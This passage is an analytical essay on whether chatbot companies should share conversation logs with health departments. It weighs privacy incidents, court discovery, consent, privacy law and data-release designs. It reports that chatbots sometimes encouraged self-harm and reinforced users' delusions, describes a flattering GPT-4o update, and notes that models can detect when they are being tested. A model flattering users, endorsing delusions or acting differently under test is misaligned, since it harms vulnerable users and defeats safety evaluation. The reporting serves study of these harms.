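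The links didn't show the account holder's name, but some users had typed enough about themselves to be recognisable. OpenAI withdrew the option within days, called it a short-lived experiment and began working with search engines to remove the pages. By then other people had copies. 404 Media reported that one researcher had collected almost 100,000 of the conversations.

That August, Forbes found that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok's share button had published them without warning users that search engines could find them. The ChatGPT users got a warning and had to tick a box, so they had formally agreed, but many of them probably thought they were sending a link to one person.

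### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line, an American non-profit, connects people in distress with counsellors by text message. It gave anonymised conversations to Loris.ai, a for-profit company it partly owned. Loris used them to develop AI that helps customer service agents understand sentiment in chats, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*.

The helpline said that the data was fully scrubbed and that Loris could access it only in a secure environment that the helpline controlled. It also quoted the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, which had called it "a model steward of personal data". EPIC replied that it had based those words on a discussion about data for academic research, not on a technical review, according to *The Verge* (2022).

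Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement within days of Politico reporting it in January 2022. danah boyd, a founding board member who had supported sharing data, wrote in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* that the board had concluded it was wrong to do so. According to Trujillo (2025), writing for the helpline, the organization required Loris to return or delete the data and made no money from sharing it. Deleting a transcript doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, and a commenter in *Suicide hotline shares data with for-profit spinoff*, an online forum discussion, objected that Loris would keep the models it had already built.

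None of these accounts describes anyone identifying a texter. EPIC objected to the commercial use of crisis messages no matter how well the helpline de-identified them. A health department's purpose is much closer than customer service to what the texters wanted. But people who text a helpline in a crisis are asking for help, and few are thinking about any other use of their messages, even a good one.

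### The New York Times case

The ChatGPT users whose conversations went to lawyers for the New York Times and other publishers had no part in the copyright dispute. The publishers wanted 120 million conversations, so OpenAI proposed a de-identified sample of 20 million. In October 2025 it offered instead to search that sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work.

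This would have been a kind of mediated access, and the court refused it. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order for the full sample on 5 January 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). He agreed with the magistrate judge that the safeguards gave users enough privacy. He also distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose phone calls investigators had secretly recorded, because the users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. That is true, but someone who chooses to tell a chatbot about a suicide plan may not want a newspaper's lawyers to read about it.

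The first version of the 20 million conversation sample that OpenAI produced, in December 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang called the data "unusable", according to a motion by the News Plaintiffs (2026), and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes access controls meant to stop the publishers from copying or printing chats that aren't directly relevant.

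In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before OpenAI introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the publishers asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had deleted billions of logs and had hidden its ability to search them. OpenAI replied by accusing them of trying to "rewrite history", as reported in MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). By 2 November the publishers were waiting for a summary judgment, a decision without a full trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

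The lawyers are looking for copied articles, so they have little reason to identify anyone, and the risk to any one user is probably small. But the users had no way to refuse. A court could also order a health department to hand over chatbot transcripts in a case unrelated to health, and the department's agreement with the company might not protect the transcripts.

### Do people fall silent when they expect to be watched?

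Samaritans, a British charity that runs a helpline, launched an app called Radar on 29 October 2014. The app searched the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed for phrases that suggested distress, and emailed the subscriber when it found one. The charity reasoned that the tweets were public, so "user privacy is not an issue". It didn't notify the people whose tweets were searched or ask for their consent.

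Many of those people objected. According to Samaritans, they feared that bullies could use the alerts and that people who were struggling would start censoring themselves on Twitter, where they had found support. The charity suspended Radar after nine days, apologised, and later deleted the data.

The Information Commissioner's Office concluded that the Samaritans Radar app had risked causing distress and was unlikely to comply with data protection law. In its letter, reproduced in full in Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015), the regulator mentioned media figures suggesting that only 4% of the alerts were genuine. It rejected the argument that public tweets were free to use, because an email from Samaritans carries more weight than the original tweet. It knew of no complaint showing that anyone had suffered damage in the short time the app ran.

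The petition *Shut down Samaritans Radar* claimed that people were withdrawing from Twitter and that Radar had put some of them off phoning the helpline. The second effect would be serious, but it is the campaigners' claim, and nobody appears to have measured it.

Researchers have measured similar effects elsewhere:

- **Soldiers.** In 2011 Christopher Warner and colleagues compared the US Army's routine health screening of a brigade back from Iraq with an anonymous survey of soldiers from the same brigade. The anonymous survey found rates of depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts that were two to four times as high.
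- **Teenagers.** In 1997 Carol Ford and colleagues played recordings of a doctor's visit to 562 Californian school pupils. Of those who heard the doctor promise confidentiality, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive information, compared with 39% of those who heard no promise.
- **People talking to software.** In 2014 Gale Lucas and colleagues had 239 adults talk to an animated interviewer. Those who believed that a computer controlled it were less afraid to disclose and showed more sadness than those who believed that a person did.
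- **People searching the web.** In 2017 Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker examined 282 Google search terms in 11 countries, before and after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government. Searches that might get someone into trouble with the government fell. Searches on personally sensitive subjects also fell outside the United States, but not clearly within it.

The study of soldiers is the most relevant because it measured suicidal thoughts, and it found the largest effect. But the routine screening put a soldier's name on a record that could affect their career. A county count contains no names, and users who understood and believed that might behave more like the soldiers in the anonymous survey. Lucas and colleagues' result is more worrying for a secure research room, where a person would read the chat. None of the four studies followed chatbot users before and after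 a company announced that it would share data with a health department, so the size of the effect on chatbot users is unknown.

Users' silence would also make the data misleading. If a tenth of suicidal users stopped writing about their plans after an announcement, the county counts would fall by a tenth, and the health department might think its prevention work had succeeded. The company could reduce this problem by announcing the programme in a few states first and comparing them with the others.

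### Consent from someone in crisis

When people first asked Crisis Text Line for help, it gave them a link to a 50-paragraph disclosure about its data sharing, according to *The Crisis Text Line Responds to Scrutiny Over Sharing Data with For-Profit* in The Waltonian, a university newspaper. Critics doubted that people in crisis could fully consent. Silicon Republic reported similar doubts about whether users had understood what they were agreeing to.

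Chatbot companies still rely on agreements of this kind. In August 2026 OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that the user had consented to its terms and privacy policy, which say it may disclose prompts to third parties (quoted in MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026)). Even if a court accepts this argument, that would establish only that the terms bind the user, not that she expected anyone to read her chats.

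A person in crisis may still be able to make decisions. In research that Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum published in 1995, about three-quarters of patients hospitalized with depression performed adequately on every test of their ability to make treatment decisions, compared with about half of those with schizophrenia. But these patients were considering their own treatment with an interviewer present. A person planning suicide who messages a chatbot late at night has no one to explain a consent form, and may agree to anything to get a reply.

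The company could ask for consent at another time. If it asks everyone when they open an account, most people will be thinking about recipes or homework and won't imagine what they might write two years later. If it asks a few weeks after the crisis, people can decide calmly about something they have already written. But it can't ask those who have died, and reviewers may need their conversations most. An abusive partner who checks the person's phone could also see a message about "your conversation on 14 November".

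Hanson cites Vermont's H 814 as an example of a law that requires consent for collecting and sharing sensitive data and lets people later withdraw it. Hanson warns that the people most relevant to detecting self-harm may be the ones who refuse or withdraw consent. When a user withdraws, a company can delete the transcript and leave the user out of future counts, but it can't recall a table it has already published.

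Opt-outs also distort the counts if people in distress opt out more often than others. In the county with 100,000 users, 150 plan suicide in a normal week. If 10% of all users opted out, but 30% of the suicidal ones did, the company would count 105 cases among 90,000 users. The rate would appear to fall from 0.15% to about 0.117%, a drop of 22%, even though the true rate had not changed.

Abuse victims, undocumented migrants and people seeking abortions have the strongest reasons to opt out, so a health department would learn least about the people it might most want to help. People who never noticed the opt-out setting would stay in the data. The publishers in the New York Times case complain of a similar gap. The billions of logs they say are missing include chats that users deleted or had told ChatGPT not to keep. Leaving out those chats weakens the publishers' evidence but follows the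 users' wishes.

Consent also can't cover the suicidal brother in his sister's chat. She can agree for herself, but not for him.

### Privacy laws where HIPAA doesn't apply

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises. In 2023 it required BetterHelp, an online counselling service, to pay $7.8 million for sharing users' health information with advertisers such as Facebook after promising to keep it private. This protection depends on what a company has promised, so users have less of it when the company promises little.

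Several states go further, with laws that cover conclusions about a person's health as well as what the person wrote. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers information that a company can reasonably link to a person and that identifies their past, present or future physical or mental health, including anything the company infers from other data. A company needs consent to collect such data for anything beyond the service the person asked for, separate consent to share it, and a signed authorisation to sell it. People can have their data deleted and can sue.

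The act makes exceptions for properly de-identified data and for some research in the public interest that an ethics board has approved. The county counts in request (a) could probably qualify as de-identified if the groups were large enough. The transcripts in request (b) might not, because removing names leaves other details that could identify users. In that case, reviewers would need each user's consent or another exception.

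Connecticut amended its privacy law in 2023 to cover consumer health data, defined as personal data that a company uses to identify someone's physical or mental health condition or diagnosis. An unread transcript might therefore fall outside the definition, but a classifier's label of "suicidal planning" is much harder to exclude. Companies need consent to process or sell this data, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

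These rules are in tension with the laws that require chatbots to detect suicidal users. Hanson points out that to comply with the detection laws, a company has to analyse conversations and infer people's mental state, which produces the kind of data that these rules restrict. A company can argue that detection is part of the service, but it is harder to argue that sending the results to a health department is too.

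In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health data as a special category, which a company may process only under a listed exception, such as the person's explicit consent. Other exceptions cover public health and scientific research, but they depend on EU or national law that includes safeguards. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the rules on special categories cover data that reveals sensitive facts only indirectly. In 2024 it held that a customer's online order for pharmacy-only medicine is health data even if the medicine needs no prescription. A suicide-risk label on an identifiable account would almost certainly count as health data too.

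A newer EU regulation, the European Health Data Space, creates a way to get the kind of access the invented department wants. From March 2029, public bodies and researchers will be able to apply for permits to analyse many types of health data in secure environments, and people will be able to opt out. The regulation forbids using the data for decisions that harm a person or a group, including those about jobs and insurance, so it would prohibit what the driver's employer did with the statistic about late routes. It covers data from wellness apps, but its duties fall mainly on health and care organisations, which may not include a company that runs a general-purpose chatbot.

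## The case for sharing, premise by premise

None of these laws settles whether a company should share its logs when it legally could. The argument that it should has five premises:

1. The logs show something about people's health that no other source shows.
2. Someone would make a better decision because of it.
3. Less intrusive sources can't supply it.
4. The company can release it in a form that keeps enough of its value at an acceptable risk.
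5. The people who bear the risk share in the benefit.

The case for sharing holds only if all five premises are true. If a health department could get the same facts from a survey, it would have no reason to ask for chats. Even a table that exposed no users would be pointless if it didn't change any decision.

The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that campaigns on technology's social effects, argues for sharing chatbot conversation data. It reports that clinicians can't study how chatbots affect people over weeks and months, and that independent experts can't check companies' safety claims, because neither group can get good records of real conversations. It accepts that privacy is a serious concern but considers it riskier to let only the companies hold the data. The Center also advised the lawyers for Adam Raine's family, who are suing OpenAI, so it isn't neutral about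 the company.

### What the logs show

Sophie Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, knew her daughter was anxious and sleeping badly in the autumn of 2024. Months after Rottenberg died in February 2025, her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry on her laptop, according to NPR. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line, though it is unclear whether she contacted it. Reports from clinicians could not have included her suicidal thoughts, because she had kept them from her therapist.

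Raine's log also shows how the danger grew. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) gives the figures from his parents' complaint. OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, when he died. An image he uploaded on his last day scored 0% for self-harm risk.

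The data in request (a) would not have shown this rise. The department wants to count users, so Raine would have added one to his county's total in a December week and the same in an April week. If the company had counted only flags with more than 90% confidence, many of the weekly totals might have left him out.

OpenAI reads the same log differently. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), it objected that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he used ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). His parents had amended their complaint the month before. The new version alleges that OpenAI's own policy documents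 show it removed suicide-prevention safeguards twice before he died, according to a summary, *News Alert* (2025). An investigator could learn from a transcript what Raine and the chatbot wrote, but not why he died, and would also need to know which safeguards OpenAI had switched on at the time.

Two studies of the same 19 people show what researchers can learn from whole logs. The first, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), uses 391,562 messages collected from people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or from their families. The researchers read samples, listed 53 kinds of behaviour and narrowed the list to 28. A language model then checked every message for those behaviours. Two researchers reread the 81 messages that the model had marked as suicidal and confirmed the label for 69 of them.

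After those 69 messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time. Conversations went on more than twice as long after either party expressed romantic interest, though this doesn't show that the romance prolonged them.

In the second study, *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested whether the chatbot was driving the delusions or only echoing them. They labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. A statistical model in which the chatbot's messages could affect what the user wrote later fitted the logs much better than one in which they couldn't.

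The user's influence on the chatbot was strong but faded by half in about half a turn, while the chatbot's influence on the user lasted nearly twice as long. The largest effect was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its own later ones, on average roughly tripling the odds that it would endorse a delusion again. Mehta and colleagues conclude that safety tests should check both whether a chatbot avoids a bad reply and whether it can recover after one. A company could act on that conclusion, which nobody could have drawn from counts of crisis referrals.

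In both studies, many of the participants came from the Human Line Project's support group, journalists referred others, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so we can't use the results to estimate how common such conversations are. Neither study had a comparison group of people who talked to a chatbot just as much and stayed well. Because nobody could ethically run an experiment, a third factor such as lack of sleep might explain part of the pattern. The labels were also unreliable. The majority of three human raters disagreed with about a third of the "delusional" labels that the model gave to user messages.

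Only a company could easily supply the missing comparison, by finding thousands of equally long conversations on the same subjects and checking how many went wrong. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share borderline cases as well as confirmed harms, because the borderline ones could reveal early warning signs.

A company reviewing chat logs wouldn't have the user's medical history. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a woman with no earlier psychosis who had been short of sleep, was taking prescribed stimulants and was prone to magical thinking. Her psychiatrists could consider these risk factors alongside her chats. A reviewer with only the chats might have blamed her psychosis entirely on the chatbot.

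### Who would act, and on what

A health department that saw a rise in suicidal planning in chatbot conversations could call local hospitals and schools, ask the crisis line to add staff, or send counsellors. It would need to learn of the rise within a week or two, which noisy weekly counts would allow in a large county. The department would then check whether emergency visits had also risen. If they had, the chat count would have added little. If not, staff would have to decide whether to act on the chat count alone, and nobody has shown that they would or should.

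A trial could test whether the counts change what staff plan to do. The company could send weekly counts for a few large counties for a year, and each week the staff could write down their plans before and after seeing the count. If the plans were nearly always the same, request (a) would fail on this premise, however well the company protected its users.

Yearly figures are too slow for catching faults in a chatbot. Under California's SB 243, a fault that appeared in January 2027 would first affect the report due in mid-2028, about 18 months later, and by then the company would probably have replaced the model. Yearly figures are more useful to legislators. According to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services, American states introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026 and passed 16 into law. Legislators did this without knowing how often chatbots miss a crisis, which would have helped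 them decide what to require. Many of these laws ask for the number of referrals, but that rate can't be worked out from referrals alone.

Regulators have also acted without rates. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The logs could still help them, but a lawsuit has to show what a product did, so the attorneys general have more use for the details in request (b) than for a weekly count.

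The company can change the most, and do it fastest. It can withdraw a model, show the crisis line sooner or make the chatbot less agreeable. GAO notes that making a chatbot less agreeable requires adjusting several settings, including its standing instructions and the rewards used in training. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. An outside agency that received weekly figures would barely have noticed the problem by then.

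The best objection to this premise is that the company already has the logs. If the Raines' figures are right, OpenAI's software flagged their son's messages hundreds of times and nobody stepped in. The company lacked a person with both the authority and the motive to act on them. Sharing helps only if the recipient has both. A health department can put a counsellor in a county but usually can't make a company change its chatbot, so findings about harmful replies would have to reach a regulator that can.

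### Surveys, investigations and donated chats

Surveys are the least intrusive source and the best one for some questions. The share of young Americans who ask chatbots for mental health advice rose from 13.1% in one survey to 19.2% in a later one. In the earlier survey, 92.7% of those who had asked for advice found it somewhat or very helpful, according to Open Minds' *Adolescents Are Using Generative AI For Mental Health Advice*. An incident log contains only flagged conversations, so it would make the advice look mostly unhelpful.

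But surveys are too small to measure rare events. Among 1,000 respondents, OpenAI's weekly rate of 0.15% would amount to one or two people. Surveys record what people thought of the advice, not what the chatbot wrote, and someone may well call a chatbot helpful after it has confirmed their delusion. They also miss people who have died.

Clinicians could ask patients directly about chatbot use. Shaddy Saba, a social worker at New York University, told Mills Rodrigo that a clinician who doesn't ask is "flying blind". An emergency department could add a question for patients who arrive after a suicide attempt, and the answers would go into a medical record that HIPAA already protects. Some clinical notes already contain this information. Moore and colleagues cite a search of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed them.

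Doctors can also learn what happened afterwards, which chat logs rarely show. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no history of mental illness. After eight weeks of intense chatbot use, he believed he could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from American tariffs. He went into a psychiatric ward voluntarily. Seven months after he left, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

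Death investigations could provide data on chatbot use by people who died before a clinician could ask them about it. CDC's National Violent Death Reporting System already combines death certificates with reports from coroners and police, and investigators could add chatbot use to what they record. Rottenberg's case suggests that asking relatives would not be enough, because in February 2025 her parents did not know she had confided in a chatbot. Investigators would have to check the person's devices, with the family's permission, and would still miss deleted chats.

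Lawsuits produce full logs too, but only for families who sue, and Rottenberg's parents decided against it. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported in July that the number of cases alleging that ChatGPT led people to harm themselves could soon double to 50 or more.

Other people donate their chats. Etienne Brisson started what became the Human Line Project by searching Reddit for similar stories and inviting people to fill in a form. He told Michigan Public (2026) that in the first week he wrote to about 25 people and got around 10 answers, six of which involved a death or a hospital stay. Because he looked for people with such stories, the high share of severe cases doesn't measure how dangerous chatbots are.

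The archive is still useful for questions that don't depend on a rate. Brisson estimates that only about 5% of the conversations that ended in delusion or psychosis began with someone seeking therapy. Although the people who submit stories may not be typical, this is a good reason not to limit safeguards to mental health apps. Donors can also answer follow-up questions. Moore's team interviewed many of its participants, whose accounts matched the logs.

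WildChat, the public collection, is much larger but less suitable. Its creators gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations. Someone planning suicide might avoid such a service, or might use it without understanding that their conversations could be published. Only about 0.2% of the conversations that McBain and colleagues examined were requests for help with a psychological problem. The Center for Humane Technology also says that many of the chats are with obsolete models and that their origins are hard to verify.

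Researchers can avoid users' data by writing test messages themselves. In a 2025 test by Moore and others, chatbots responded appropriately to suicidal thoughts about 80% of the time. A regulator could run tests like this every week without anyone's permission. They work well for single replies but less well for problems that build up over months. The Center for Humane Technology also points out that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

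Greene-Sanders suggests Congress could fund studies that follow people over time. Volunteers might agree to link their chats to their health records, much as half a million people have agreed to share medical data with the UK Biobank. These studies would give researchers the chats, the outcome and a comparison group, all with consent. They would take years, and the people who confide only in a chatbot may be the least willing to join.

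Together, these sources cover much of request (b). They can reveal new kinds of harm and, in some cases, what happened to the person. Only the company has the data to determine how often a harmful reply occurs among all of a chatbot's users, or whether suicidal planning rose in one county last week.

### Five ways to release the data

The four forms of release and the secure research room would serve the state's request in different ways:

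| Form of release | What it would answer | Risk that remains | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-identified transcripts | (b), including faults nobody expected | Relatives, neighbours or AI agents recognise a user, and nobody can recall the copies | Everyone who ever holds a copy |
| One labelled row per conversation | (a), and how often known faults occur in each model version | An unusual mix of county, week and age singles someone out | Every recipient, and the company's classifiers |
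| Written summaries of groups | Common faults, for (b), but not the exact words | A description includes a telling detail, or an attacker plants chats to extract one | The company, which runs the system and checks the results |
| Table of counts, with noise | (a), in large counties | Employers or insurers act on a true finding about a group | The company, to count honestly and add the noise |
| Secure research room | (b), including the exact words | A reviewer recognises someone, or a court demands the reviewers' notes | The reviewers, and the company, to supply the right conversations |

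For request (a), noisy counts are good enough to try. The department loses usable counts for small counties, as the county calculation showed, but it doesn't need any conversation text. For request (b), analyzing the transcripts inside the room preserves nearly all their value without releasing them. Releasing de-identified transcripts would add little except convenience, and it is the only option in the table whose risk keeps growing after the release.

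Some of the researchers who have worked most closely with these conversations won't publish them. Mehta and colleagues released a yes-or-no label for each message but no text, timestamps or original identifiers. They warn that others could use similar methods to profile vulnerable people, exploit them at their weakest moments or keep them in harmful conversations for longer. Moore and colleagues won't release their logs in full either. They do want companies to share anonymised records of harm with researchers and health authorities, but through secure repositories rather than published files.

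The case against ever releasing rich text is strong. Editing can't reliably hide the author, the chats describe relatives who never consented, and nobody can undo a mistaken release. But researchers have to read some of the text before they know what to label. Moore's team couldn't have written its list of 28 behaviours without reading the logs. Mehta and colleagues then needed only the sequence of labels to work out who was influencing whom. This suggests letting a few people read a limited number of transcripts on site, and using labels or counts after that.

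The Center for Humane Technology goes further and wants companies to build a shared system that any approved researcher could query. It reasonably objects that partnerships such as Anthropic's pilot are temporary and depend on knowing someone at the company, and that a researcher who relies on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish bad news about it.

One model for the sharing proposal is Sentinel, the US Food and Drug Administration's system for checking the safety of medicines. Researchers send a question to the hospitals and insurers that hold health records, and only the answers come back. Those hospitals and insurers didn't make the drug, so they have little reason to hide a side effect. But a chatbot company would be answering questions about its own product, so an outside auditor would need to be able to rerun some of the queries and check that no records were missing.

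### Separate channels for counts and investigations

Request (a) requires the county and the week but no text, while request (b) requires the text but rarely the county. If the company handles the requests separately, it can remove the text from the data for (a) and the location from the data for (b), rather than including both in every record of a combined file.

Published results could also expose someone when combined. Suppose the department publishes a count of one harmful reply in the driver's county for the week of 16 November. A few months later, a report describes, without naming a place, how a chatbot helped a parent plan a birthday party after she had mentioned her own death. A neighbour who reads both could guess who she is, even though neither identifies her to a stranger. The department should therefore publish counts of harmful replies only for the whole country, broken down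 by model version.

Consent also works differently for weekly counts than for investigations. A company can't ask every user about every weekly count, so the noise and the size of the groups have to protect users instead. An investigation might involve a few dozen conversations, and reviewers could begin with users or families who have agreed. Adam's Law requires companies to keep some records of children at risk for at least three years, so more of those conversations should still exist when a family asks.

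Using the same reports for surveillance and enforcement could also distort the numbers, because a company that might be fined for each harmful reply it reports has a reason to define "harmful" narrowly. Staff who investigate harm should therefore be able to draw their own random sample of conversations, including ones the company never flagged.

Drug regulators already use individual reports to identify suspected side effects, then use a system such as Sentinel to test how common they are. For chatbots, reviewers in the room could describe a fault they had found, and the company could build a classifier to count how often it occurs. The reviewers would share the description without letting anyone's record leave the room.

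### Who benefits

Suppose the bus driver's chat is part of a weekly count that goes out after the week ends. Her county is probably too small for a rise to show. If the department acts, it will most likely help someone else, later and in a bigger place. A hospital patient's record also helps strangers, but the patient gets treatment during the same visit, and the driver gets nothing comparable from the count.

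Request (b) does better here. If reviewers find that a chatbot tends to offer a crisis line once and then drop the subject, and the company fixes this, everyone who uses that chatbot benefits, including the driver in her next conversation. People in small counties benefit as much as people in cities.

The gains may still be uneven. All the transcripts in the two delusion studies were in English, so a safeguard based on them might work less well in Spanish. Mehta and colleagues warn that automated labels may misread religious or culturally specific statements as delusions, and that groups who had little part in the labelling could be mislabelled more often. A devout user might then have her account restricted because of research intended to protect people like her. For these reasons, Mehta and colleagues consider their method unfit for screening whole populations.

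A human response would help a person in crisis most directly. Reiley has asked whether the law should require chatbots to report conversations about self-harm, according to Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025). Such a rule might have helped her daughter, but it would also lead to the false alarms and police visits that could keep other users from speaking openly. Moore and colleagues suggest having crisis responders review flagged chats and join the conversation themselves. A company could do this without giving a health department any data, so it isn't an argument for sharing logs, though outsiders would need some data to check whether it worked.

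Some of the people most affected want others to read the chats. Reiley gave NPR her daughter's entire conversation with Harry. The Raines chose to keep only part of their son's transcripts under seal, and the Human Line Project's donors knew that researchers would study the chats they donated. Their consent is a sound basis for starting investigations, but it doesn't extend to the driver, who has told nobody.

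The department could make the exchange fairer to users by deciding in advance what it will give back. It could pay for crisis counselling in every county whose users it counts, including those where the noise will always hide an increase.
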